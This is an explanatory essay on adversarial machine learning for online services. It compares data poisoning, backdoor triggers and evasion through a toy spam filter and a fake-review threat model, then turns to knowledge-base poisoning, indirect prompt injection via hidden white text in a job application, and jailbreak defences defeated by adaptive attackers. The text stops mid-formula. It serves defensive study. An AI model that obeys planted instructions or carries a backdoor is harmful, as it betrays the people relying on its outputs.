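# Threat analysis before defence in machine learning: weighing poisoning against evasion for online applications

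## Online applications that learn, and the two attacks on them

Machine learning is the practice of fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To build a spam filter, for example, developers give an algorithm many messages already labelled as spam or legitimate. The algorithm finds which features go with each label, producing a model that sorts new messages. An online application is a service that acts on data arriving over a network from people its operator does not control. Examples include webmail, search, fraud screening, content moderation and chat assistants, many of which now depend on machine-learned models.

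This lets an attacker either craft an input that the finished model gets wrong (evasion) or corrupt the data a model learns from so that the next model misbehaves (poisoning). The field that studies both attacks is adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the closest thing the field has to a shared terminology. It sorts the known attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's aim, and what the attacker controls and knows. Defences against poisoning and evasion sit in different parts of a system and have different costs, and few operators can afford all of them. Threat analysis means working out who might attack, by what route and to what effect before choosing among those defences.

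### One email through the pipeline

In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) analysed two industrial platforms, Uber's Michelangelo and Google's TensorFlow Extended, and listed the components of a typical one. The example below follows an email through a webmail service with roughly those components.

The email arrives. The outside sender has complete control at this step, choosing every word, the attachments, the time of sending and the number of copies.

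The serving component passes the email to the current model, whose verdict sends it to the inbox or the junk folder. Outsiders cannot alter the model at this step, but they can learn from it. A spammer with an account on the same service can send test messages to that account and see where they land. Bitton and colleagues separate attackers who see only the decision from those who also see the model's confidence in each possible answer, because an attacker can use the confidence scores to judge whether a failed attempt came close.

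Next the service logs the message, the verdict and what the recipient did with the message, and puts these records in a data lake, a large store for raw data. The sender's words are now in that store even though the sender has no password to it.

A logged message is of little use for training until it has a label. Labels may come from recipients who click "spam" or "not spam", from paid moderators, from software that applies fixed rules, or often from a mixture of these. Anyone who can open accounts can also click those buttons. In other set-ups, an outsider can supply the example but cannot choose its label. Vassilev and colleagues describe malware-sharing services where anyone may submit a file and antivirus signatures determine its label.

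The service then has to retrain, because spam changes from month to month and a model fitted to last year's mail gets worse (concept drift, in Bitton and colleagues' paper and elsewhere). The pipeline pulls fresh data from the data lake, checks it for anomalies and shifts in its statistics, cleans it, turns it into features, splits it into training, validation and test sets, and fits a new model. Outsiders ordinarily have no access to this pipeline. The anomaly check is the main barrier between their data and the model, and since it looks for statistical change, small or slow contributions presumably have the best chance of passing.

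The last step is release. The pipeline tests the new model on held-out data and compares it with a baseline, and the service tries it on a small share of live traffic before it replaces the old one. A monitor then checks for declining performance. The outsider's influence on this step is easy to miss. If the held-out data come from the same logs as the training data, both contain the attacker's messages, and a corrupted model may pass the test.

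A retraining loop is the route by which inputs, clicks, reports and labels return to the model as training data. An online application need not have one. If a service trains its model once, on data it bought, and never updates it, strangers can still evade the model but cannot poison it through the application. A retraining loop is also different from online learning, which means updating a model continuously as data arrive. A webmail service that retrains every Sunday on the past week's mail is an online application with a retraining loop but no online learning. A factory could run online learning on readings from its own sensors without being an online application. The terms sound alike, and it matters which one a warning about poisoning refers to. Vassilev and colleagues discuss recorded poisoning of a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware classifier, and stress that the operators of all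 three kept updating their models on newly received data.

Someone who breaks into the operator's servers could do much more at every step. The strongest attacker on Bitton and colleagues' list has access to the entire pipeline. But stolen credentials and unpatched machines are familiar problems with known remedies, and Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity.

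### Poisoning and evasion, in words and in notation

A toy spam filter illustrates the difference. It scores each word by dividing the number of spam messages in the training data that contain the word by the number of legitimate ones that do, then taking the base-2 logarithm. It blocks a message if its words' scores add up to more than zero. Words not in the table score zero. The counts are invented.

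| Word | Spam messages with it | Legitimate messages with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 40 | 10 | +2 |
| pills | 80 | 10 | +3 |
| invoice | 10 | 80 | −3 |
| meeting | 10 | 160 | −4 |

"Cheap pills" totals +5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer instead writes "cheap pills invoice meeting", the total is −2 and the message arrives. This is evasion, in which the attacker changes the message and the filter stays the same. Vassilev and colleagues trace attacks of this kind on simple spam filters back to 2004, well before the better-known work on fooling image classifiers.

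For poisoning, suppose the attacker sends 150 junk messages that all contain "invoice" and "meeting". Recipients report them as spam, quite rightly, and the reports enter the next training run. "Invoice" now appears in 160 spam messages against 80 legitimate ones and scores +1. "Meeting" stands at 160 against 160 and scores 0. An honest message reading "invoice for the meeting" used to total −7. It now totals +1, and the filter blocks it. Every label in this attack is true, so an operator who audits labels finds nothing wrong. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed much the same thing on a real filter, SpamBayes, which they rendered useless while controlling only 1% of the training messages. (The 150 planted messages in the toy would be about 7% of a training set of 2,150.)

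A model trained on data D gives input x the verdict f(x; D), and the correct verdict is y. An evader leaves D unchanged and looks for a change t to the input, small enough to preserve the message's purpose, such that f(x + t; D) ≠ y. A poisoner adds a set of samples Dp to the training data so that f(x; D ∪ Dp) ≠ y for inputs x that the poisoner may never modify.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, divides the attacks into three kinds by the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to raise the error rate on ordinary inputs, as the "invoice" and "meeting" attack does, until legitimate users can no longer rely on the system. Targeted poisoning aims at particular inputs and leaves the rest alone. Nelson and colleagues also demonstrated an attack of this kind, which kept victims from receiving specific emails. In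 the toy filter, an attacker might send junk mail containing the distinctive words of a rival's tender shortly before it was due, so that the filter blocks the tender. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to respond to a trigger, a pattern the attacker chooses. For example, the attacker's own accounts might exchange a few hundred harmless messages containing the string "zqx7" and mark them all "not spam", which gives the string a strongly negative score. Ordinary mail never contains the string, so the filter works as before for everyone else, but any spam containing "zqx7" gets through.

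| Attack | Training data | Input at time of use | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | D | x + t | The altered input |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | D ∪ Dp | x | Ordinary inputs in general |
| Targeted poisoning | D ∪ Dp | x | A few inputs the attacker chose |
| Backdoor | D ∪ Dp | x + t | Any input that carries the trigger t |

The notation also brings out a difference in how an attacker searches for a good attack. Evasion is a search over t with the model held fixed. Poisoning, in its optimised form, is a search with another search inside it. Cinà and colleagues write it as choosing a perturbation δ of the poison samples, from a set Δ of permitted changes, so as to

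maximise L(V, M, θ\*), where θ\* minimises the training loss on D ∪ Dp(δ).

Here M is the model, θ\* its parameters after training, L its error and V a set of clean samples. The attacker wants the model to do badly on clean data after the victim has done their best to train it. To evaluate one candidate δ exactly, the attacker would have to run the whole training procedure, so researchers use approximations. Many attacks, including the word lists and the trigger string above, skip the optimisation, though Cinà and colleagues observe that simple triggers may be less effective and easier to detect.

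Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's design. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers assume it mainly to test defences against the worst case. A black-box attacker has little or no inside knowledge, but can send inputs and read the answers, as any user can, or build a substitute model and hope that attacks that work on it also work on the target. Attackers between these extremes, who might know the type of model but not its parameters, are usually called grey-box. All three terms apply to both poisoning and evasion. An analyst also needs to record an attacker's access, aims and budget.

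### Assets, threats and risk

The terms for describing risk come from general information security. Bitton and colleagues, adapting a NIST scheme, define an asset as the data, components, processes and services that need protecting. For the webmail service, assets include the model file, the logs, the labelling process and, on a generous reading of "services", the filter's reputation for not losing people's mail. A vulnerability is a characteristic that leaves an asset open to attack. In machine learning, Bitton and colleagues locate it in the inherent possibility of systematically manipulating what goes into a model, so it is often not a programming mistake. A threat is a potential violation of a security property, such as the integrity of the filter's verdicts or the availability of the service, and an attack technique is a way to bring that violation about. For example, someone making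 the filter block customers' mail is a threat, and flooding the filter with junk full of business vocabulary is a technique for doing it.

NIST's general guide to risk assessment lists four elements: threats, vulnerabilities, impact and likelihood. Likelihood here means the chance, over a stated period, that someone attempts an attack and succeeds. Severity is impact rated on a scale, where impact is the harm a successful attack does before the operator stops it and repairs the damage. Risk combines likelihood and severity, which is close to how Vassilev and colleagues define it. They decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends on the application.

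When an attack's probability and cost can both be estimated, their product is the expected loss. If the webmail operator believes there is a 5% chance in a year of a poisoning attack that would cost $200,000 to put right, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. Evasion fits this formula less well. At least one disguised spam message is almost certain to get through in a year, so the probability of that happening is little help in estimating the loss. It is better to count the messages. If 20,000 get through in a year and each does 50 cents of harm, the loss is also $10,000. These figures are made up, but the difficulty is real, because poisoning looks like a rare accident and evasion like a running cost.

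### Four cases that strain the distinction

The distinction so far is that poisoning happens during training and evasion happens during use. Four kinds of attack do not fit clearly into either category, and what an analyst calls them affects where the defender looks.

The backdoor is the least difficult of the four cases because its classification is settled, although the attacker must act twice, planting the trigger in training and presenting it in use. Vassilev and colleagues class it as poisoning, and note that no other attack in the literature requires control of both training data and test data. Most defences accordingly apply before release. Of the six families that Cinà and colleagues distinguish, five work on the training data, the training procedure or the model, and the sixth filters suspicious inputs during use. A team that treats backdoors only as a training problem may overlook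 the sixth. Routine accuracy tests usually reveal indiscriminate poisoning, which lowers performance across the board, but they are weak protection against a well-made backdoor, which leaves performance on clean inputs almost unchanged.

A backdoor attack requires the attacker both to influence training and to send an input that triggers the backdoor. Needing both is a reason to think backdoors unlikely in a closed system, but it is a weaker reason for an online application, where anybody can send an input. For an online application, the estimated likelihood of a backdoor therefore depends on the attacker's access to training.

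A harder case is an evasive input that the system later learns from. Suppose the spammer sent 150 copies of "cheap pills invoice meeting", which got past the toy filter, no recipient reported them, and the service treats unreported mail in the inbox as legitimate. At the next retraining, "cheap" has a spam count of 40 against a legitimate count of 160 and scores −2, while "pills" has 80 against 160 and scores −1. Plain "cheap pills" now totals −3 and reaches the inbox. The evasion has become poisoning, possibly without the spammer intending it.

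NIST's taxonomy has no class for this sequence. The first half fits its definition of evasion, and the second half fits its definition of data poisoning, in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The nearest named variety is clean-label poisoning. The sequence fits the definition given by Vassilev and colleagues, in which the attacker does not control the labels. It hardly fits the description given by Cinà and colleagues, in which the poisoned sample keeps a label that matches its content, because here the label is false. A closer match is an incident that Vassilev and colleagues list among real-world poisoning attacks, in which someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware sample to a continuously updated malware service until it misclassified the ransomware family.

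A defender who logs the incident as evasion will probably adjust the filter and close the ticket, leaving the 150 mislabelled copies in the data lake until the next training run. A defender who also expects poisoning will purge or relabel the copies, and perhaps stop treating a lack of complaints as approval. Relabelling can turn the copies into useful training data, because a message that corrupts a model when labelled "legitimate" can make it more resistant to evasion when labelled "spam". Adversarial training, one of the better-supported defences against evasion, similarly generates evasive inputs and trains the model on them with their correct labels, although it usually reduces accuracy on clean data somewhat.

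Many assistants built on large language models use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents relevant to a question in a separate knowledge base and gives them to the model along with the question. An attacker who can add a document to that knowledge base, such as a forged refund policy, can change the assistant's answers even though the model is not retrained and its parameters stay the same.

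Researchers routinely call this poisoning, and NIST uses the name "knowledge base poisoning". But in the NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues classify it under indirect prompt injection, separately from data poisoning, which their glossary limits to training data. They associate it with an attacker who controls resources that a model consumes while in use. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) attribute to NIST a definition of data poisoning that includes "training or inference data", which NIST's text does not support. By the definitions given earlier, planting the document counts as evasion, since D is unchanged and the attacker has altered part of what the model receives at the time of use.

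Deleting the malicious document from the knowledge base ends the attack, though it does not undo harm already done. Cleaning the training set or retraining the model has no effect. The useful controls are limits on who may write to the knowledge base and checks on what the system retrieves. A defender who plans for a long recovery because the attack is called "poisoning" will overestimate its severity.

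The last case is an instruction hidden in an input to a language model. Suppose a company uses a model to summarise job applications, and one applicant includes a line in white text on a white background telling the model to recommend the candidate. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, because a third party planted the text rather than the model's user. They call it direct prompt injection if the user types the overriding instruction, and a jailbreak if the user does so to get round restrictions on what the model may produce. In their taxonomy, evasion appears only in the half on predictive models, which classify or estimate, and not among the attacks on generative systems.

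A hidden instruction fits the broad definition of evasion, since the trained model is unchanged and an input makes it misbehave, but the cause is different. A disguised spam message falls on the wrong side of a boundary the model has learned, whereas a hidden instruction works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so text supplied as material to summarise can function as a command. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, a flaw in which a database executes commands that somebody typed into a form. The comparison suggests a different response from the one evasion calls for. Training can make a model less likely to follow such text, but they consider current mitigations incomplete and suggest that designers assume injection will sometimes succeed and limit what the model can reach, for example by splitting work among models with different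 permissions. The harm then depends less on the model's error rate than on whether it can send email or run code.

Planted documents and hidden instructions enter a system by the same route, so it is fair to ask whether distinguishing them is useful. Apurba and colleagues tested both on a language model that classifies network traffic by consulting similar past records from a base of 2,000. They first relabelled attack records as benign and returned them to the base. With 30% of the base poisoned, the system's macro-F1, an accuracy score that weights rare and common classes equally, fell from 0.270 to 0.167, while one or two planted records made no difference. They then appended an instruction to a retrieved record. This flipped the classification in 0.6% to 2.4% of cases when the record appeared with four clean ones, and in 35% to 55% when it was the only record retrieved.

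As expected, a check that a record's label agrees with its content affected the outcome under relabelling, while a filter for instruction-like text barely did. This gives some support for treating the two attacks as distinct. The evidence for the defences themselves is weak, since from 5% poisoning upward the defended system scored slightly below the undefended one, and with a single retrieved record the defence had nothing to re-rank. Even on clean queries, the detector was poor compared with a conventional classifier, which scored 0.678.

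## What a threat model states, and why it comes before defence

A threat model is a written account of who could attack a system, what they would gain, and how much money and effort the attack would take. For a planted document, answering these questions matters more than classifying it as poisoning or evasion. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) defines a threat model as "a profile of attackers, describing motivation and capabilities" and pairs it with a security goal, a requirement that protects some asset. For the webmail service, "customers' mail reaches them" is a security goal, and "a rival bidder with 50 accounts wants one tender to go missing" is the beginning of a threat model.

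### The parts and their history

A full threat model covers the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability, strategy and budget. Researchers put this list together gradually, and many threat models still leave out the budget.

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies attacks, rather than attackers, along three axes. The influence axis separates causative attacks, which alter training, from exploratory attacks, which do not. These correspond roughly to poisoning and evasion, except that exploratory attacks also include probing a model to learn about it. The security-violation axis separates integrity attacks, which get something harmful past the model, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. The specificity axis runs from attacks on one particular input to attacks for which any error will do. Taking the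 two ends of each axis gives eight classes. The paper's running example is an intrusion detector, a program that watches network traffic for break-ins. An attacker might want it to miss one particular break-in, or to block so many legitimate connections that administrators switch it off.

In the 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues added the attacker's motives. Attacker and defender each assign a value to every verdict the model could give on every input, and a verdict that is very bad for the defender is usually good for the attacker. A virus author gains when the detector misses a virus, and an unscrupulous merchant gains when it blocks a competitor's customers as intruders. By default, they assume the attacker knows the training algorithm and often something about the training data, because they would rather overestimate an attacker than underestimate one. But the attacker may have no control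 over the labels if staff label the data by hand.

In one of their examples, the attacker needs no false label. A spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both contain the same nine different words, so a filter that scores words one by one, like the toy filter, cannot distinguish them. If the harmless version enters the training data as legitimate mail, the pitch is more likely to get through. The spammer's main difficulty is timing, because the filter has to retrain before the campaign starts.

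Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field's first decade, arranged all this under four headings: goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. To the goal they added privacy violations, and the question of whether the attacker needs one specific wrong answer or would accept any. They write the attacker's knowledge as

θ = (D, X, f, w),

where D is the training data, X the features, f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters. A white-box attacker has all four, and other attackers estimate what they lack. Biggio and Roli object to the idea that a black-box attacker knows nothing. Anyone attacking a malware detector knows that it detects malware, and needs some idea of which features it uses, because a change that touches none of them has no effect.

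Capability includes the distinction between poisoning and evasion, plus the limits that the application puts on changes to the data. A malware author can insert instructions that never run but cannot delete the ones that do the damage. If Dc stands for the attacker's starting samples and Φ(Dc) for every permitted modification of them, the strategy is to

choose D′ from Φ(Dc) so as to maximise A(D′, θ),

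where A measures how well the result serves the goal. Strategy is therefore not a separate guess. Once an analyst has filled in the goal, the knowledge and the permitted changes, they can simulate the best available attack and see how much damage it does.

Bitton and colleagues turned these headings into lists for production systems, with eleven kinds of access, eight kinds of knowledge and three goals (tampering, denial of service and information disclosure), and built a scoring system for attacks on top. The kinds of knowledge run from the complete pipeline, through the exact model, its settings, the algorithm, the training data, the raw data and the data's statistical properties, down to a general idea of the task. Anyone borrowing their codes should copy the descriptions too, because the numbering skips AK7 and the paper defines task knowledge as AK9 but later cites it as AK8. A more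 serious problem is that "access" to data can mean either reading it or adding to it, and the poisoning attacks in the same paper require adding to it.

None of these schemes has a separate heading for the budget, although Barreno and colleagues derived a lower bound on an attacker's work in 2006. Recent papers on language-model agents often specify a budget. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, and may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds, but has no access to the model's weights. Researchers testing a defence have good reason to assume a large budget, since they want to know whether the defence can fail at all. An operator estimating the likelihood of an attack needs a realistic figure, because few people will attempt an attack that costs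 more than it earns.

### A threat model for a seller who posts fake reviews

Suppose a fictional online marketplace uses a model to screen customer reviews, and star ratings affect a product's search ranking. Only buyers may post reviews. The model publishes or hides each one. The marketplace retrains the model every month, counting a review as genuine if it stayed up for 30 days without a successful complaint. A seller of phone chargers wants better ratings.

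The seller's goal is to get fake five-star reviews onto one listing. This is a targeted integrity violation, and the only error that helps is classifying a fake review as genuine. The seller doesn't want to ruin the model in general, because that would help every other cheat on the site. A seller who wanted a rival's honest reviews hidden would have an availability goal and would need a separate threat model.

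**Knowledge.** The seller knows the task and the published rules for reviewers, but not the algorithm, the features or the training set.

**Capability.** The table goes through the eleven kinds of access that Bitton and colleagues list.

| Access | Does the seller have it? |
|---|---|
| AC1 Whole pipeline | No |
| AC2 The exact model | No |
| AC3 The model's outputs | Only for the seller's own reviews |
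| AC4 Raw data | Can add reviews, and can read the published ones |
| AC5 Training data | Can add to it, because the marketplace retrains on reviews |
| AC6 Labels | Partly, by leaving a fake unreported for 30 days |
| AC7 Validation data | Can add to it, if it comes from the same reviews |
| AC8 Similar reference data | Yes, every published review on the site |
| AC9 Queries that return scores | No |
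| AC10 Queries that return decisions | Yes, by seeing whether a review appears |
| AC11 Sensors | No, there are none |

The permitted changes are narrow because every review has to praise the charger, read as if a customer wrote it, and come from an account that bought one.

The seller has a budget of $2,400. Each fake review costs $12 for the account and the refunded purchase, so the budget covers 200 reviews. Each review that stays up brings in $30 of extra profit.

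The seller's strategy is to spend $240 on 20 reviews in different styles, see which survive, and put the remaining money into the style that did best. This is evasion, but the surviving reviews then enter the next training run labelled "genuine" and poison the model, as the unreported spam did in the toy filter.

Each fake costs the seller $12 and earns $30 if it survives, so the campaign pays only if more than 40% survive. A defence that holds survival at 35% removes the seller's reason to continue. Raising the cost of a fake to $30, perhaps by making refunds slower and harder to disguise, would do the same without changing the model. The marketplace could also close most of the poisoning route by no longer treating 30 quiet days as proof that a review is genuine.

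The seller's 200 reviews could matter even if they are only 0.01% of, say, two million training examples. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues treated the fraction of the data the attacker controls as the quantity to watch. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) presents extensive evidence that, for large language models, the absolute number matters instead, so attacks get easier as models and their training sets grow. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) found something compatible on a smaller scale in *Amulet*, a software library for testing how defences interact with different risks. They planted a backdoor in a three-billion-parameter model that sorts sentences by sentiment. It worked 98% of the time with 67 poisoned records out of 67,349, and about 19% of the time with 6. Neither result concerns review screening, and the seller is not planting a trigger,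 but together they are reason enough to write "200 reviews" in the threat model rather than "0.01%".

### The argument for analysing threats first

The case for doing this work before choosing defences has four premises.

1. "Secure" has meaning only relative to a stated set of attacker actions.
2. A defence against one attack may do nothing against another, or make it easier.
3. Defences cost money and accuracy.
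4. Budgets are limited, so no operator can have every defence.

Conclusion: an operator should work out which attacks to expect before choosing defences.

There is also an assumption that the list leaves out, namely that the analysis is accurate enough, and cheap enough, to improve the choice.

Security is relative to an attacker, since no learning system is safe against everything an attacker might do. Barreno and colleagues point out in the 2010 paper that if an attacker has arbitrary control over all the training data, it is hard to see how the model could learn anything useful. Every claim of security therefore excludes some attackers, and in practice it matters whether the excluded attackers are specified.

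Published defences show what happens when the threat model doesn't come first. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined defences against evasion. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), most of those defences shared a weakness that an attacker could exploit with minimal effort. The field concluded that defences should be tested against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and adjust to it.

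The same problem seems to have recurred in research on language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success. Attackers who adapted and had ample resources beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. The earlier reports may still have been accurate, because many evaluations in this area use a fixed collection of known attack texts, and a defence can stop all of them. But readers were not told that such a result shows security only against an attacker who sends those texts and never changes them.

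A defence can still help after attackers adapt to it. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a guard for AI agents kept some protection in all six risk categories after attackers had three rounds to adjust to it. The guard cut attack success from 43.3% to 8.3% for privacy and data flow, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for the category that the paper calls specification integrity. These figures also depend on the attacker, who in this case stops after three rounds.

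Defences do not transfer reliably between attacks. As early as 2006, Barreno and colleagues matched defences to classes of attack. For attacks on training, they proposed regularisation, which penalises complicated models so that individual data points have less influence. For attacks on a trained model, they proposed hiding information from the attacker. Randomisation was the only defence they proposed for both, and they described all these proposals as speculative.

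The claim that a defence can make a different attack easier rests mainly on work by Weng, Lee and Wu (*On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, 2020). They put a small visual mark on 5% of the training images, leaving every label correct, and trained one network normally and another with adversarial training, the standard defence against evasion. They measured how often the mark made each network give the attacker's chosen answer. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs.

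| Images | Training | Correct on ordinary images | Correct on evasive images | Backdoor succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Their explanation is that adversarial training pushes a network towards bold, stable features and away from faint patterns that a small change can erase. A trigger that always accompanies one label is a bold, stable feature. However, methods that find and remove a backdoor after training worked better on the adversarially trained networks, in one case leaving 1.2% of backdoor attempts successful instead of 39.3%.

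The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper criticised the word "trade-off" and suggested a narrower claim, that robust models rely on different features and so pick up triggers in correctly labelled images more readily. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, called the findings incomplete because the result depends on the type and strength of the adversarial training. When they trained on CIFAR-10 images with small changes to each pixel, a backdoor that used a small patch still succeeded every time at a perturbation limit of 12/255. At 16/255 it almost never did, but accuracy on clean images dropped to about 70%. Training on slightly warped images stopped the patch while keeping accuracy near 85%, but it did not work well against a trigger blended across the whole image, which the per-pixel training handled.

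*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises the common view at the time that models hardened against certain attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. Even the possibility is a reason to analyse threats before choosing a defence, because an operator cannot tell whether adversarial training will help, harm or do nothing without knowing what kind of trigger to expect.

The number of poisoned records can matter as much as the kind of attack. Waheed and colleagues trained their sentiment model with differential privacy, which protects personal data by limiting how far any single training record can affect the result. The strictest setting cut the backdoor's success rate from 98.9% to 2.0% against 67 poisoned records. Against 3,367, the success rate was 98.6%, nearly the same as with no defence. Testing only one of these quantities would have led to the wrong conclusion about the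 other.

**Defences cost accuracy as well as money.** Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's error under evasion into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of ordinary inputs the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but would get wrong after a permitted change. Defences that push the decision boundary away from the data reduce boundary error, but often with some increase in natural error. Zhang and colleagues used this to design a training method that lets the operator set the balance between the two errors, and it won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 entries.

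In the results of Weng and colleagues, the defence lowered accuracy by 10.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 16.9 on ImageNet. The loss can be much smaller: a filter that deletes suspicious words cut the backdoor's success rate in the sentiment model to about 8% and lowered accuracy by roughly two points. Still, on a marketplace that screens a million reviews a day, two points means 20,000 more mistakes a day, and these affect honest customers even when nobody is attacking.

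Defences do not always reduce accuracy. On a set of census records, Waheed and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly improved resistance to evasion and left accuracy slightly higher, at 83.7% against 82.0%, a difference they treat as noise. So the premise should be that defences often reduce accuracy, and operators have to measure the loss in a trial on their own data.

An operator who is unsure which attack to expect cannot simply defend against all of them, because defences can reduce a model's accuracy. Since a defender does not know a backdoor's trigger in advance, Gao and colleagues combined pixel changes and warping in one training method. Averaged over seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, the method cut the attack success rate from 97% to 2.4%, but accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. The protection is respectable, but the loss of accuracy is large for a defence that covers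 a single family of attacks.

Combining separate defences adds further burdens, mostly on engineers' time. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) surveyed 35 published defences covering evasion, poisoning, privacy, fairness and other risks. About 30% had no public code or only a third party's version. They fitted 11 into a common pipeline, which gave more than 700 possible combinations. How well a combination worked depended on the stage at which each defence acted and on the order of defences within a stage. The experiments used one small image classifier.

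Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts for *AI Security Priorities*. They add that cost, integration and organisational capacity can delay a fix that already exists. Their experts also ranked priorities separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness. A national deterrence strategy ranked first for importance, while a shared library of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. An operator with a fixed budget likewise needs to know both how much an attack matters and how cheaply it can be stopped.

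### Objections

Real attackers need not follow the assumptions in a threat model. Gilmer and colleagues made this point in 2018 about research on evasion, much of which assumes that the attacker may change an image only by an amount too small to notice. Few real attackers have any reason to accept that limit. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, redraw it or send a different picture.

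Spam is a historical example, described by Biggio and Roli. Filters in the early 2000s read text, and spammers responded by misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones. In 2005 they began putting the whole message inside an attached image, leaving the filter little or no text to read. Defenders responded with fingerprints of known images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random visual noise, much like the distortion in CAPTCHAs. From 2005 on, any defence that assumed "the attacker edits words" had the wrong threat model.

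Eykholt and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that academic papers often assume attackers who are too powerful. Their example is a 2023 attack in which a doctor or nurse hides an improper look at a patient's records from a model that checks the hospital's access logs. The attack requires full access to the model and knowledge of at least 30% of the week's log, about 24,700 entries. A clinician who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of 140. Anyone with that much access would probably be on the technical staff and could bypass the detector altogether.

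Both complaints are justified, but they concern threat models whose entries are wrong because they were taken from a research convention instead of the application. The image-spam story suggests that it is better to list the attacker's access than the attacker's techniques. In 2004, a list of techniques would probably have read "misspells words, adds good words". A list of access would have included the sender's control over every part of the message, including attachments, and that entry would have remained correct through every later trick. It would not have predicted image spam, but it would have shown that a text filter covered only part of what the sender controlled.

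A different objection is that plenty of security work needs no threat analysis. Access controls, logs, limits on how fast an account can send queries, and old copies of the model to fall back on are useful against almost anyone. Eykholt and colleagues provide some evidence for this in the case of evasion. They report that most evasion attacks need a period of probing first, which looks so unlike ordinary use that simple detection methods can stop existing attacks before they begin. Yet all 31 evasion defences in a widely used IBM toolkit work only on the model or its inputs, not on the system around it.

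This objection is right if "first" is read strictly, because an operator who postpones access controls until a threat model is ready has made a mistake. But general measures protect against less than the objection implies. The seller in the example probes with 20 purchases spread over several weeks, which look like ordinary purchases. The seller never breaks into the system, and the poisoned data arrive through the same form that honest customers use. Even setting a rate limit requires a small threat model, because somebody has to decide how many queries are too many and whether an attacker can get round the limit by opening more accounts.

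Threat models also go out of date. An analysis finished before launch covers the attackers known at the time, and *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes how attackers then gain an advantage. They learn a little about the defence's limits from each failed attempt, while the typical defence retains nothing from the attempts it has blocked or missed. In the paper's tests, two adaptive attacks on language models defeated both fixed defences. Assumptions can become outdated even when no one is attacking. It was reasonable to assume that a few hundred bad examples could not matter in a very large training set until evidence showed that they could.

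The usual reply is to repeat the analysis. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues described evaluation as a continual process of determining the attacks, testing resilience against them and strengthening the system. The cycle Biggio and Roli recommend is weaker on this point because it places the repetition before deployment. An online application also needs repeated analysis after deployment, at least when the operator starts retraining on user data, accepts a new kind of input or changes where labels come from. The objection also applies to a defence chosen without analysis, which goes out of date just as fast and leaves the operator with no written assumption to check when it fails.

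### How much of "first" survives

Operators should not wait for a complete threat analysis before they adopt general security measures or respond to an attack already under way.

The experiments above support a narrower rule, that an operator should not adopt a defence against a particular attack, such as adversarial training or differential privacy, before writing down who the attacker is and what they can change. The benefit of these defences vanished or reversed depending on details such as the shape of a trigger or the number of poisoned records, and ordinary users bore much of the burden. Biggio and Roli's cycle includes the same condition, since the designer develops a countermeasure only if the simulated attack has a relevant impact. Some analyses should therefore end with a decision to add no defence.

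A threat model's weak point is still any assumption it fails to list. None of these studies compares operators who analysed threats first with operators who did not. They show that defences fail when the assumptions about the attacker are wrong, which is evidence that the assumptions matter but not that analysts are good at getting them right. The seller's threat model took only about a page, but its most useful result depended on an estimate that each surviving fake is worth $30 to the attacker. If the true figure is $60, the break-even survival rate drops from 40% to 20%, and a defence that holds survival at 35% no longer makes attacks unprofitable.

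## How likely each attack is: access and cost

The charger seller posts fake reviews only if more than 40% of them survive, because each one costs $12 and brings in $30. That rule is a small likelihood estimate, and it can be generalised. The likelihood of an attack depends on reach (how many people are in a position to try it), motive (how many of those would gain from it), cost (what an attempt takes in money, time and risk) and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Someone with reach and a motive has reason to try when

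s × G > c,

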